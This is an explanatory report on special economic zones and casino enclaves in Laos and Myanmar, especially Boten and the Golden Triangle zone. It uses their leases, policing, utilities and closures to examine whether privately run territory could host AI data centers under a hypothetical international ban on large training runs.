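# Special economic zones and casino enclaves as privately governed territory, and whether they could shelter AI data centers

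## Concessions, special zones and the idea of an AI prohibition

A special economic zone (SEZ) is an area where a state's rules on tax, customs, investment or administration differ from those in the rest of the country. Most are industrial parks, ports or business districts. In a few, including several along the borders of Laos and Myanmar, a private company does much of the governing. It employs the guards, arranges the electricity and has a say in who may live there. Some of these places grew up around casinos, including Boten and the Golden Triangle zone in Laos and Shwe Kokko in Myanmar. The founders of Próspera, in Honduras, set it up under a Honduran law that allowed private jurisdictions, not around a casino.

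If governments banned AI development above some level, a leased, privately run territory might still be able to host it. The casino towns look like a precedent, because they sold a neighbor's citizens what the neighbor had outlawed, and some stayed open for years after outsiders tried to shut them down. But they depended on that neighbor, or another one, for customers, power and phone lines.

An AI prohibition would be a binding international ban on training or building AI systems above a set level. None is in force as of December 2026, so its likely terms have to be inferred from published proposals. These set numerical limits on the size of a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and on the concentration of AI chips in one place. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Chip concentration is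 measured in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A very large training run needs many thousands of such chips and the electricity to run and cool them, so any ban would have to apply to particular buildings, and nearly all buildings stand on some state's territory.

### From tax relief to private government

A concession is a contract that gives a company long-term rights over land and often some public functions on it. That company, the concession holder, runs the zone day to day. The grantor gives the land and protects the company, and is usually a state but sometimes an armed group. The host state is the state whose internationally recognized territory contains the site, whether or not it controls the site. Myanmar is the host state of Shwe Kokko, although a militia allied to its army controls the ground there. In Laos, the host state is also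 the grantor.

Most SEZs are simpler than this. Aliu, Mansour and Waerzeggers (2026), in *Special Economic Zones and How to Tax Them*, an International Monetary Fund guide, put the number of zones at 79 in 1975 and more than 6,000 today. These zones mainly offer relief from taxes and paperwork. About 64 percent exempt every firm inside from corporate income tax, often for a limited period, and nearly 90 percent waive customs duty on capital goods such as machinery. The standard description in *PEDL Synthesis Paper Piece No 1*, which goes back to a 2008 World Bank Group study, has four elements: a marked and usually fenced area, a single management, benefits only for investors physically inside, and a separate customs area with simpler procedures. It does not include police powers or courts.

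Private management is also common. According to Aliu and colleagues, private companies own and manage about 44 percent of SEZs worldwide, though governments still approve and regulate these zones. Such a company is something like the landlord of a large business park. It builds roads and rents out plots, but the police still handle crime.

An enclave is a bounded area inside a state where a private company does much of the governing. The company holds the concession and also polices the area, supplies utilities, registers residents or controls entry, or does all four. Nikkei Asia's *Will Laos' economic zones boost growth or bring in criminals?* describes the Golden Triangle zone as having entry checkpoints, its own security forces and its own prison. A Lao law enforcement source told the reporters that ordinary police "can't just go in there" and that only someone at ministerial level could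 act. The zone covers about 10,000 hectares, compared with a median of 186 hectares for SEZs in Aliu and colleagues' figures. Laos gives it the same legal label as its other special zones, so the label alone does not reliably indicate who governs a zone.

### What a lease transfers

A lease of land does not transfer sovereignty, the legal title to govern a territory. International law presumes that the grantor of a lease keeps residual sovereignty, as Carrai (2019) explains in *China's Malleable Sovereignty Along the Belt and Road Initiative*, a study of a Chinese company's lease of Hambantota port in Sri Lanka. A foreign power may have exclusive use of an area, and even exclusive jurisdiction over its own forces there, but it gains no title if it holds those rights with the host's consent. Carrai adds that no general body of rules governs international leases, so much depends on the wording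 of each agreement and the relative strength of the parties.

The lease of the New Territories, the mainland district and islands that make up most of Hong Kong's area, shows how much control a state can hand over while keeping title. China leased them to Britain in 1898 for ninety-nine years. The *Convention Respecting an Extension of the Hongkong Territory*, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, gave Britain "sole jurisdiction" over the leased land, except that Chinese officials already stationed in the walled city of Kowloon would continue to exercise jurisdiction there unless that conflicted with the military defense of Hong Kong. The exception caused trouble for decades, and in 1948 China was still citing the convention to argue for its rights in the walled city. For most residents, though, the British government was the one that mattered. The lease expired in 1997, and Britain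 returned the territory along with the parts of Hong Kong that China had ceded outright.

The gap between title and control is even wider at Guantánamo Bay, because the lease has no fixed end. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the United States and Cuba* (1903) recognizes Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty" and gives the United States "complete jurisdiction and control". Under a 1934 treaty, the lease lasts until both governments agree to change it or the United States abandons the base. Since 1959, Cuba has called for the United States to leave, without result. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), a case about whether prisoners at the base could challenge their detention in American courts, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Cuba holds *de jure* sovereignty, or legal title, and found that the United States holds *de facto* sovereignty, or actual control. It also observed that no Cuban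 court could hear the prisoners' claims.

The 1903 lease of Guantánamo Bay limited the land to use as a coaling or naval station and "for no other purpose". Whether a prison fits that clause is debatable, but Cuba has had no court or police force there to enforce its reading. Sri Lanka did enforce a limit on use at Hambantota. In 2018 the Chinese company that runs the port held back a final payment of $585 million because it wanted to use an artificial island there for entertainment. Sri Lanka's government refused, saying the agreement covered only port and marine activities, and the company paid and dropped the idea. Carrai still thinks the company will probably stretch the terms in future, because China is much stronger in any negotiation.

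The lessees at Hong Kong and Guantánamo were states with navies. A casino company is in a weaker position because it has no claim to sovereignty and, if the grantor wants it gone, can stay only with the help of soldiers or of officials it has won over. Even the Hambantota company, which the Chinese state owns, is a legally separate person from that state.

A lease therefore does not automatically exempt land from a treaty. If Laos joined an AI prohibition, leased land in Laos would still be Lao territory, and Laos would still be responsible for what happened there. Enforcement would be difficult, however, if Lao inspectors could not enter the land or their superiors preferred not to send them. If an armed group granted the lease, the host state may have signed a treaty it cannot enforce there.

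### A checklist of powers

Legal title is a poor guide to who controls an enclave, so each one needs an inventory of who does what. The same six headings apply to a casino town, a charter city or a data center under special law.

| Power | What to establish | Usual answer in an ordinary SEZ |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Who granted it, for how long, who may sublet it, and who can cancel the contract | The state, or a private developer with state approval |
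| Security | Who commands the guards, and whether state police can enter without the company's agreement | State police, with private guards for the site |
| Courts | Whose law applies, who settles disputes, and who can detain or punish | National law and national courts, sometimes with arbitration for investors |
| Borders | Who checks people and goods, and who issues visas and residence papers | National customs and immigration officers, often on site |
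| Utilities | Who supplies electricity, fuel, water and internet, and who could cut them off | National or licensed suppliers |
| Money and taxes | Which currency circulates, who collects taxes and fees, and who pays the officials | National currency, with reduced national taxes |

Few enclaves can be classified clearly under every heading. *Contested Borderlands* (2024), which draws on fieldwork in the Golden Triangle zone between 2014 and 2018, describes powers divided between the company and the Lao state. The company could sublet land, review business applications and run its own guards, who passed unresolved cases to the Lao police. Lao officials issued residence papers to foreign workers, licensed businesses and collected taxes. The state therefore kept considerable formal powers, but the company funded the salaries, bonuses and pension allowances of Lao officials in the zone and adjusted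 them according to how well the zone was doing, which gave those officials a personal interest in the company's profits. Scholars disagree about whether such arrangements weaken the Lao state or extend its reach into a remote district.

Many border enclaves buy electricity, fuel or internet service from a neighboring state or a foreign company, so neither the grantor nor the concession company may control these utilities. The grantor can promise land for ninety-nine years, and perhaps promise to keep its own police away, but it cannot promise power from another country's grid. A power cut leaves a casino with dark gaming floors and fewer visitors, but it stops a data center entirely.

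### Why casinos stand at borders

Gambling bans create customers who are willing to travel. China forbids casinos everywhere except Macau, and Thailand has long forbidden them altogether, so both have many people with money to spend and no legal casino nearby. A casino just across the border is the quickest and cheapest for them to reach. Laos and Myanmar had land along these borders, much of it poor and far from the capital, where a company offering to build roads and pay rent faced little competition from other investors. Laos began experimenting with SEZs in 2003 with a zone built around a casino near the Thai border, according to Nikkei Asia. Boten, at the Chinese border, catered to Chinese gamblers.

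An earlier example is Mong La, a town in Myanmar on the Chinese border, in an area controlled by a former communist militia. The militia's leaders authorized casinos there in 1998. In 2003 China closed the crossing to Chinese citizens from outside the area because it was worried about its own officials gambling. Casinos reopened elsewhere in the militia's territory. The founders of Boten and of the Golden Triangle zone both ran gambling halls in Mong La before going to Laos.

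Operators on a border risk losing customers because the neighboring country can stop its citizens from crossing. Online gambling avoids much of this risk. Jeremy Douglas, then the regional representative of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), told Nikkei Asia that an online operator in a remote Lao zone could have customers in China, Canada or Britain. It could also mix money from all of them, which made the business attractive for money laundering.

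Southeast Asia had more than 340 land-based casinos by early 2022, according to a UNODC report covered by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The number had grown rapidly since 2019, when a crackdown on Macau's gambling sector began. When the pandemic restricted travel, many casinos near the Chinese and Thai borders turned to online fraud. An operator with empty hotels, internet lines and practice in moving money across borders already had most of what a scam center needs. UNODC (2024) describes illegal online casino operators adding fraud and cryptocurrency laundering to their existing business, and finds extensive evidence of organized crime in casino compounds, SEZs and border areas. Myanmar's Karen State, on the Thai border, was an early case. Researchers at the United States Institute of Peace began reporting on illicit gambling operations there in 2020, according to the institute's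 *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024).

Of the enclaves' businesses, fraud comes closest to what a data center would do there, since both operate over a data connection and neither needs visitors. Fraud has also proved hard to suppress. UNODC's *Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that pressure was displacing scam compounds from the SEZs and border areas where they had gathered, and that the syndicates were moving into more remote parts of the region and beyond it. Some have also looked for ways around the outside internet supplier. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* lists satellite equipment for scam operations among the illicit cargo that criminal groups hide in ordinary sea freight.

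## Boten: a casino town in Laos closed after China cut its power

Boten lies in Luang Namtha Province in northern Laos, where the main road from China's Yunnan Province crosses the border. In the 2000s a company registered in Hong Kong turned a farming village there into Golden Boten City, a casino resort with Chinese guards, money and telephone lines. Chinese authorities later cut off most of the resort's customers, its telephone service and, by one account, its electricity. The casinos closed in spring 2011. Another company then took over the site, which now has a railway station, nearly 1,000 businesses and a plan for a data center.

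*Enclaves of Improvement* (Nyíri, 2012) gives the fullest account of the casino years. It is an anthropological study based on three periods of fieldwork between 2008 and 2011, and many of its figures for investment and population are the managers' own estimates. *Bungle in The Jungle* (Forbes Asia, 2011), a magazine report from a visit that May, describes the casinos' last days. The two accounts differ on the lease and on the timing of China's measures.

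### The lease

According to Nyíri, a Hong Kong company called Fokhing leased 16 square kilometers for thirty years, with an option to renew twice, and the zone opened in 2007. Forbes Asia reports a ninety-nine-year lease of 21 square kilometers and dates it to 2003. *A Border Town's Second Gamble*, a later photo essay by Wan for the online magazine ChinaFile, repeats those figures and names the signatory as Huang Mingxuan, the businessman who chaired the project.

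The dates are compatible, since a developer could easily have signed in 2003 and opened four years later, but the terms conflict. Thirty years renewed twice comes to ninety, which someone may have rounded up to the familiar ninety-nine, but that is a guess. Nyíri's figures are safer because they come from long acquaintance with the zone and its managers, and because the area matches that of the special economic zone on the site today, which covers 1,640 hectares (16.4 square kilometers). However, the boundaries may have moved when the zone changed hands, so only the contract could settle the question.

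Laos charged little for the land. Both accounts cite a Chiang Mai University professor who put the concession fee at $700,000 a year until 2010, $2 million a year from 2011 to 2013, and $2.4 million a year in 2014 and 2015. By Nyíri's figure for the area, the initial fee was about $440 per hectare a year. In return, the company could levy its own taxes and administrative fees and keep nearly all the proceeds. Sounh Manivong, a director general in the Lao planning administration, told Forbes Asia of the deal, "Nobody knows why this was allowed, or what they paid."

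The government also moved the original villagers to roadside settlements about 20 kilometers to the south. One of them, who ran a grocery stall when the magazine's reporter met her, said the compensation had seemed fair. But she no longer had rice fields, and said the villagers would go back at once if they could.

### Who held which powers

Two committees governed the zone. The investors appointed the Economic Committee, headed by Huang, who gave management posts to several relatives from his home village. The Lao prime minister's office appointed the nineteen members of the Administrative Committee, but the company paid them. Nyíri reports that the company called the place a special zone from the beginning, more than two years before Laos formally designated it as one in late 2009 or early 2010.

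A prime ministerial decree of October 2010 confirmed much of what was already happening. It made the investors' committee, not the state's, responsible for security, public order and the allocation of land. It also allowed the zone's administration to enact its own legislation and to issue identity cards and license plates that were valid throughout Laos. The administration had begun issuing the plates before the decree.

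The company's security force had about 700 members, in a zone that by the managers' figures had 4,800 employees and small business owners in the peak season of 2010. The guards staffed a booth at each entrance and marched in formation in uniforms resembling those of the Chinese police. The zone had no comparable system of justice, and the decree had no provisions for settling disputes or protecting residents' rights. Lao casino staff told Nyíri that Chinese suspects, and the bodies of Chinese murder victims, used to go quietly back across the border. When an unidentified driver killed a Lao casino dealer on her motorcycle, the company paid her family 40,000 yuan.

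Chinese visitors could at first reach the casinos without passing through Lao immigration, because Laos had placed its border post on the far side of the zone. This left a strip of Lao territory between the two countries' checkpoints, which the company policed. In the zone, shops and casinos accepted only yuan, and clocks were set to Beijing time, an hour ahead of the rest of Laos. Hotel receptionists followed Chinese check-in rules, so even Lao citizens had to show a passport to take a room.

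The telephone networks and the internet connection also came from China. Nyíri does not name the source of the electricity, but it apparently came from China too, since Forbes Asia reported that China cut it off.

Nyíri concludes that "much of the sovereignty is vested in a private corporation", while China and Laos each kept some control. He does not regard Boten as an outpost of the Chinese state. The original company was registered in Hong Kong and its general manager was Taiwanese. The managers had adopted Chinese slogans and uniforms on their own initiative, to borrow the authority of a strong neighbor. When Nyíri asked the office manager why the zone hung banners with Chinese government slogans, she answered, "Those things that Laos does not have, we need to borrow."

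The political scientist Danielle Tan, whose work Nyíri discusses, sees more benefit for Laos in these arrangements. She argues that Chinese investors and migrants give the Lao state the money and skills to control highlands it had never governed closely. Nyíri adds that, on this reading, the special zones are tax farms, in which the state sells the right to collect taxes for a fixed sum and the buyer keeps what it collects. Boten's fee schedule fits that description well. Nyíri and Tan can both be partly right, since a government may sell powers it barely used and still hope to take them back. By 2010 Laos was beginning to take some back at Boten, but by then China was putting far more pressure on the zone.

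### How China emptied the casinos

In early 2010 Chinese media reported that security staff at Boten were detaining and torturing gamblers who could not pay their debts, to make their families pay. According to Forbes Asia, touts had been driving around Chinese border towns offering free trips to the casinos, and some of the people who accepted were held hostage. Residents told the magazine of bodies dumped in the river. An official of the development company acknowledged hearing of killings and disappearances. The company defended itself by saying it did not run the casinos, which belonged to a dozen or so small operators from abroad.

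China's foreign ministry warned citizens against going to Laos to gamble. That spring Chinese border guards began turning back travelers without a visa, although Lao rules allowed them to get one on arrival. Border passes, which let holders visit a limited area of Laos, also became harder to obtain. These measures hurt the recruiters' package trips, and China could carry them out entirely on its own side of the border. Forbes Asia, citing a Yunnan tourism official, reports that China severely tightened access in April 2011 and calls the return of visas the final blow. Nyíri, who describes the steps in more detail, dates the start a year earlier, so there may have been two rounds.

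In December 2010 Yunnan's police department ordered the three Chinese telephone companies operating in Boten to stop their service. The companies had to obey even though the lines were in Laos. The order mattered because many of Boten's richest customers never went there. They gambled by proxy, telephoning instructions from China to a stand-in at the table. A customer who lost heavily could refuse to pay and leave the stand-in to face the casino.

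The zone switched to Lao telephone companies, which charged more. By January 2011 few gamblers were arriving, and five of the twelve companies running gambling halls had left. Nyíri attributes this to both the border controls and the telephone cutoff.

The evidence for a power cut is weaker. Forbes Asia reports that China shut off electricity and telecommunications in March 2011. Nyíri follows events through May and mentions no loss of electricity, while Wan mentions one only after the casinos had closed. Forbes Asia's account is plausible because Yunnan's provincial government had used the same method in 2009, when it cut water, power, telecommunications and roads to casino towns in Myanmar's Kachin State after similar stories of kidnapped gamblers. Thailand later cut utilities to enclaves around Myawaddy, also in Myanmar.

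The March power cut, if it happened, cannot have been the main cause of Boten's collapse, because most of the gamblers had stopped coming two months earlier. Some gambling also continued afterward. In May, Forbes Asia's reporter found gamblers still operating by mobile phone and internet over the Lao networks, so the halls must have had some source of power. Boten could pay to replace its telephone service, and perhaps some of its electricity, but it could not replace the customers whom China would not allow to leave the country.

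Police in Sipsongpanna, the Yunnan prefecture next to Boten, also demanded that the zone hand over some fifty gambling hall operators and employees on charges of inducing people to gamble and helping them cross the border illegally. According to Nyíri, the last and largest hall closed in April 2011, after police in Shanghai arrested its owner, a Philippine citizen, on unrelated charges. According to Forbes Asia, the last casinos closed in May, a few days after its visit. By then the largest hotel had shut and the population had fallen to a tenth of its former size. By Forbes Asia's account, Boten was receiving a few dozen people a day, down from some 10,000.

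None of these measures required Chinese officers to enter Laos, whereas in the 2009 campaign in Myanmar, Chinese troops crossed the border to raid casinos. Those casinos reopened farther inside Myanmar, but the operators at Boten disappeared.

### What Laos did

Later accounts give the Lao government a larger part in the closure. *「一帶一路」重塑寮國小鎮磨丁*, a photo report from the Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW, says Laos closed the casino in 2011 at China's request. Wan writes that China pressured the Lao authorities to shut the casinos down. Both accounts are brief retrospectives, and neither identifies an order or the official who gave it. Nyíri and Forbes Asia, writing much closer to the events, describe operators leaving as they lost business. Huang told the magazine that the casinos had shut only temporarily, for "modifications and new planning". Laos may well have given an order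 that Nyíri and Forbes Asia missed, but the casinos were already failing before one could have had much effect.

Laos took steps that brought the zone closer to ordinary administration. In 2010 it added a unit of Lao police to the Chinese security force, under a new public safety department that answered to the Administrative Committee. It also moved its immigration post so that casino visitors had to pass through Lao controls. Nyíri notes that the October decree could be an attempt either to limit the zones' autonomy or to secure it, and finds that the text favors the second reading. Meanwhile, Lao telephone companies helped the casinos stay open by selling them the service that Yunnan's police had cut off.

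The company could police the streets and collect taxes inside the zone, but it had no standing to negotiate with China over visas and border passes, so its managers responded by asking the Lao government to negotiate for them. They also told Nyíri that they planned to help Laos finance its section of a proposed railway from Yunnan to Singapore.

### A new owner and a railway

A company based in Yunnan acquired Golden Boten City from its original owners. Lao state media date the present zone, called Boten Dan Ngam, or Boten Beautiful Land, to 2012. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Government of Laos Strengthens Investment Governance and Addresses SEZs Bottlenecks* (2026) describes it as a $10 billion development. According to a promotional website for the Boten Beautiful Land Specific Economic Zone, the zone is a partnership between the Lao government and a Chinese-led consortium, investors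 can lease land for up to ninety-nine years, and gaming is not permitted.

The railway gave the site a purpose that China supported. Construction of the line from Kunming, Yunnan's capital, to Vientiane began in 2016, and trains started running in December 2021, with Boten as the first stop in Laos. Before the opening, Wan found Chinese investors and construction workers arriving in large numbers and developers predicting a population of 300,000 by 2035. The town's population is still far below that. In July 2025 developers told the Lao prime minister, Sonexay Siphandone, that they had leveled 800 hectares and put up more than 40 buildings, according to *PM Inspects Progress at Boten Beautiful Land Special Economic Zone* (2025), a report by the state news agency KPL. They also reported nearly 1,000 companies and over 10,000 workers, 60 percent of them Lao.

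That is a large change from 2010, when the casino zone had 300 Lao employees, according to a report for a visiting Lao dignitary. The town is still closely tied to China in other respects. DW reports that 80 percent of residents are Chinese citizens and that people commonly pay in yuan. Both percentages could be right, since one is a share of workers and the other a share of residents, and many Lao employees may live outside the zone.

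Lao police now operate inside Boten. Tourism Laos' *Prime Minister Calls for Tighter Oversight of Boten SEZ Amid Development Challenges* reports that on 30 June 2026 provincial police raided a building that online scam groups were using and detained 135 suspects. *Police In Laos Bust Massive 10-Story Scam Center In Special Economic Zone* (Tomas, 2026) gives the same number. The raid shows that the state can enter the zone, but not that it does so promptly, since *The Lights Dim on Laos’ Brief Bitcoin Dream* (2025), an article on cryptocurrency mining in Laos, had described Boten as a suspected hotspot for scam operations seven months earlier.

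### The planned data center

Sonexay visited the zone again on 17 August 2026. KPL's *PM Directs Measures to Strengthen Development of Boten Dan Ngam Special Economic* (2026) reports that most basic infrastructure was complete and that preparations to build a data center were under way. The US-ASEAN Business Council's summary of the visit, from early September, describes the data center as already "under construction". KPL's report is more cautious and closer to the event, and the council may only have condensed it, so it is safer to assume that construction had not begun in August.

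The project's owner, size and intended users do not appear to be public. No report on the visit names a company or gives a number of chips or an amount of electricity. Tourism Laos comes closest to stating a purpose, but says only that the project adds digital infrastructure to a zone that has concentrated on trade and logistics. That description would fit either a small facility for local banks and freight companies or a large one serving customers in China.

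The plan fits openly stated national policy, and nothing in these reports suggests an illicit purpose. Vientiane Times' *Laos eyes data centres, AI in investment push* lists data centers and AI among the fields the government wants investment in between 2026 and 2030, with hydropower as the country's main attraction. KPL's *Laos Moves Toward AI Future with Green-Powered Infrastructure Project* reports that officials have also agreed to study a special AI zone in Vientiane. The Boten zone's promotional website includes data centers among its target businesses and quotes an industrial electricity price of seven US cents per kilowatt-hour, which it describes as the lowest in the region.

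The data center would need enough electricity as well as a low price. In 2025 the developers reported that the zone's electricity infrastructure was complete, but a year later the US-ASEAN Business Council still listed electricity among the zone's problems, along with labor shortages and border procedures. During the August visit Sonexay told Electricité du Laos, the national electricity company, to plan with the developer for an adequate and reliable supply. If that company supplies the data center, Laos itself will be able to cut the building's power without sending police into the zone. China might still be able to do the same if the electricity ultimately came from Yunnan, but KPL does not report where the national company would get it.

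New electricity may come from within Luang Namtha province, where the Chinese-owned developer CGN Energy Technology (Laos) has signed agreements for 450 megawatts of wind power and 580 megawatts of solar power, though KPL does not connect either project with the data center. A large computing operation would also need the government's continued support. Laos approved Bitcoin mining in 2021 to use surplus hydropower, but by late 2025, according to *The Lights Dim on Laos’ Brief Bitcoin Dream*, it was reconsidering whether the industry was worth the electricity.

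## The Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone in Laos

The Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone lies on the Lao bank of the Mekong in Bokeo Province, near the point where Laos, Thailand and Myanmar meet. Zhao Wei, a Chinese casino operator, has run it since 2007 through his company, Kings Romans Group. Boten's casinos closed about four years after the zone there opened, when China kept their customers away. Zhao's zone has survived American sanctions and at least seventeen police raids, and the Lao state has decorated Zhao several times. In 2025, more than 500 businesses in the zone closed, and in 2026 the prime minister asked for tighter control.

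### The 2007 concession

Laos had already tried to develop the district, Tonpheung, partly to rid it of its reputation for drug trafficking. A state enterprise and a Thai company, PP Group, held the project for more than ten years and achieved nothing, according to *Development Strategy for Special and Specific Economic Zone* (2012), the Lao government's plan for the country's zones up to 2020. The government then looked for an investor with more money.

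Zhao, a veteran of Macau's casino industry, had run casinos in Mong La, on Myanmar's border with China, since 2001. *Transnational Crime and Geopolitical Contestation along the Mekong* (2023), a report by Crisis Group, an organization that studies armed conflict, describes how in 2005 China closed the crossing into Mong La, which it had already restricted, and cut off the town's electricity after a casino held Chinese citizens for ransom over unpaid debts. The casinos lost their customers and closed, which probably prompted Zhao's move to Laos.

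*Contested Borderlands* describes his concession as a ninety-nine-year lease on 10,000 hectares, with 3,000 for development and 7,000 for conservation, for a leasing fee of $850,000. The government's strategy dates the contract to 26 April 2007 and gives a smaller site of 827 hectares, with a planned investment of $87 million. Laos signed it with a Chinese-owned company from Myanmar that later registered in Laos as Dok Ngiou Kham Group, also known as Kings Romans. Zone officials say the site later grew to 3,000 hectares, according to The Star's *Golden Triangle SEZ in Laos vows safer future, new economy*. The figure of 10,000 hectares therefore probably describes the concession after Laos had enlarged it.

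It is unclear whether the $850,000 was a single payment or an annual one. Spread over 10,000 hectares, it comes to $85 a hectare. The Lao government's strategy lists a contractual obligation of $2 million for the zone, the same as Boten's, again without giving a period. Laos let the company deduct 70 percent of its annual payments to cover the cost of a 46-kilometer concrete road and 7 kilometers of riverbank protection.

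Laos also owns part of the project. Early reports put the state's share at 20 percent, and Crisis Group's sources disagree about whether it rose in 2010, when Laos made the project a special economic zone, or later, when it approved an airport. Invest Laos' official profile, *Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone*, lists the government and a private Chinese investor as the developer. The state therefore has a financial interest in the business it regulates, beyond the taxes it collects there.

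### What Decree 443/PM gives the company

Decree 090/PM of February 2010 made Zhao's project a special economic zone. Decree 443/PM of that October, which confirmed the powers of Boten's investors, set general rules for all such zones in Laos.

*Contested Borderlands* cites Article 37 for Zhao's control over the zone's economic and financial strategy. It cites Article 55 for the company's payments to Lao officials and for several powers the state keeps, including approval of major construction. Under Articles 58 and 59, state police handle matters that the company's guards cannot settle. Article 62 provides for license plates in three colors. Green plates are valid only inside the zone, yellow plates allow limited travel outside it, and blue plates, mostly for officials and other privileged drivers, allow more.

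The state also keeps the right to collect taxes and to decide whether a casino may operate, since gambling is illegal in Laos and the government made an exception for the zone. The state's weakest power is policing. The company's guards see a case first, and if they settle or hide it, the Lao police may never hear of it.

The Lao government's *Decree On Special Economic Zone* (No. 188/GOV, 2018) moved much of this authority to the state, at least on paper. It requires every province with a zone to have a Special Economic Zone Authority, a state body that answers to the Ministry of Planning and Investment.

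| Matter | Decree 443/PM (2010) | Decree 188/GOV (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The investors' committee allocates it | The developer may sublet once it has completed at least 45 percent of the planned development for the period, and only with the state authority's approval |
| Security | The investors' committee keeps order, and Lao police take the cases it cannot settle | The state authority and local government keep order, and a proposal for a zone's own security unit goes to the minister of public security |
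| Rules | The zone's administration can make its own | Zones must follow national law and their development agreements |
| Officials | The company funds their pay, which varies with the zone's results | The ministry controls the state authority's budget and staff |

The 2018 decree also makes the ministry responsible for studying whether to dissolve a zone and reporting to the government, so Laos has at least the outline of a procedure for closing one. But developers must still help fund the monitoring and inspection of investment projects, which leaves inspectors partly dependent on the companies they inspect.

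The new decree may not have changed much in Bokeo. JCLao's *New Decree Offers Tax Breaks For Investors in Lao SEZs* reports that some zones had issued rules that did not match even the 2010 decree. The 2012 strategy had noted that the contracts of older zones needed amending to fit the 2010 rules, and Zhao's contract predated those rules by three years.

### How the zone worked in practice

The fieldwork for *Contested Borderlands* began in April 2014, when the researcher arrived with a Chinese documentary maker who was to set up a filmmaking school at Zhao's request. The school closed after a month and became a clinic, but the researcher stayed on. The zone's Lao vice chairman granted access, but the researcher also needed Zhao's explicit permission to interview workers and enter the casino's facilities.

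Between 2014 and 2018, the company and Lao officials broadly divided their work as the 2010 decree provided. By 2016, Kings Romans had subcontracted 59 enterprises, and the zone had attracted about $1 billion in investment. At the border, however, company staff did part of the state's job. Casino customers from China received a ten-day pass, and the company's office on the Thai side kept their passports. The most valued guests skipped the border checks and went straight to their destination in luxury cars.

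Ordinary immigration became more formal between 2014 and 2018, but Kings Romans stayed involved. In 2014, Lao officers processed travelers with informal help from the company. By 2018, Lao and Chinese employees staffed the desks together, and group leaders in casino uniforms carried batches of passports from counter to counter, each with a 100-yuan note inside to speed things up.

Lao officials used their powers most heavily on workers from Myanmar, about 40,000 of whom lived in a settlement of shacks at the edge of the zone. Their residence permits had once cost $19 a year, but by 2018 they cost $76 for six months. The company handled and paid for Chinese workers' papers. Lao police raided the settlement for people without permits. One resident described about 250 arrests in a day and said the price of release had risen from $30 to $90. The police watched the company's dormitories less closely,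 which was one reason workers wanted to live there.

After one road accident in the zone, the company and the police together handled a case that would ordinarily go to court. A Ukrainian casino worker, whom the study calls Anita, crashed a motorbike after drinking. Her passenger, a Chinese national, went into a coma and needed long rehabilitation. Kings Romans took Anita's passport and salary card to stop her from leaving, then gave the passport to the Lao police. The police kept it as guarantors while the company arranged a private settlement with the passenger's family. The police had grounds to pursue Anita for breaking traffic law, but they took little part in any formal proceedings.

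The study treats the police role as a sign that the state was present and that the company needed it. That is reasonable, since Kings Romans already had the passport and chose to hand it over, perhaps because the family would trust a settlement more if the state backed it. But the company decided how to resolve the case, and the police helped carry out that decision. Nothing in the account suggests that the police would have insisted on a trial if the company had wanted to protect Anita instead.

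### Did Laos give its powers away?

Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from arrangements like these. The Thai scholar Pinkaew Laungaramsri calls Laos a "broker state", which trades parts of its sovereignty for foreign investment. According to *Contested Borderlands*, part of her evidence is the removal of the village of Ban Khouane to make way for the zone in 2011 and 2012. Zhao promoted its replacement as a model village, but the roofs leaked after the first rainy season, the compensation was too low and fewer people than planned got the promised jobs.

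In the anthropologist Aihwa Ong's more general theory, often called graduated sovereignty, a government exercises more authority over some places and groups of people than others, depending on their value to investors. In special zones, market arrangements take over some of the work of the state. Ong argues that the government still chooses where to loosen its control, but its policies become hard to separate from the interests of the companies it has invited in.

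Danielle Tan, Antonella Diana and Andrew Walker disagree, largely because they think Laos had less control of its borderlands to begin with. On this view, a state that barely governed a district gives up little by leasing it. Tan adds that the developer pays much of the cost of developing it. Walker, who studied the border with Thailand, objects to treating such places as exceptional, because people there had long profited from loosely enforced rules and the state had never stopped managing who lived where. Diana describes "ad-hoc experimentation", in which the government grants an investor unusual terms and can later withdraw them.

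Diana's example is Boten, where she found that the government withdrew its support for the casino out of concern for public morality. This is weaker evidence of state power than it seems, because she was writing in 2009, before Chinese pressure emptied the casinos.

These scholars were mainly explaining how the zones work, but their views imply different outcomes if Laos wanted to close one. Laungaramsri's account suggests that the government would struggle, because it would have few reliable police inside the zone, its officials would lose part of their income, and it would be acting against an investor it depends on. It would probably have to wait until China also wanted the zone closed. Until then, it would defend the company against foreign critics and act mainly against people the company could spare.

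If the view that Tan, Diana and Walker share is right, the government would gradually tighten its control as the zone became more trouble than it was worth. It might post more officials, collect more of the taxes itself and eventually bring in another developer. It could also close the zone, but that would be unattractive because Laos governs and develops the district partly through it.

Laos has never announced that it wants the Golden Triangle zone closed, so events there cannot show whether it could close the zone. They do show who prompted each intervention, whom it affected and what happened to Kings Romans afterward.

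### Sanctions and Chinese pressure

The company could police the zone's streets but not the Mekong, which brought many of its customers. In April 2011, followers of Naw Kham, a warlord from Myanmar's Shan State, seized a casino boat with nineteen people aboard and held them until Zhao paid a reported $750,000. That October, gunmen killed thirteen Chinese sailors on the river. China blamed Naw Kham, who was caught in Laos and executed in China in 2013. However, Thai and Chinese investigators concluded that Thai soldiers had probably done the shooting. China also began regular gunboat patrols with Laos and Myanmar, which ended piracy on that stretch of the river. Crisis Group thinks Kings Romans clearly benefited, since the patrols made the zone safer and the company had lost its main rival in illegal trade.

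Chinese state media praised Zhao, but China's support had limits. In September 2011 a joint Lao-Chinese operation found a large amount of methamphetamine on the casino's grounds. *Contested Borderlands* reports, citing a casino manager, that Chinese authorities detained some Kings Romans managers for their casino work when they returned to China. In 2015 Chinese authorities and local Lao officials shut one of the zone's online casinos after scams against Chinese citizens. Zhao kept his concession after both operations.

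On 30 January 2018 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Zhao and his network as a transnational criminal organization, accusing it of drug trafficking, money laundering, bribery and trafficking in people and wildlife. Zhao called the accusations "groundless", according to Crisis Group's *Stepping into South East Asia's Most Conspicuous Criminal Enclave* (2024). Three days before the announcement, a Lao deputy prime minister had given him a development prize at a festival that Kings Romans sponsored. The Lao government stayed silent about the accusations and continued to support him.

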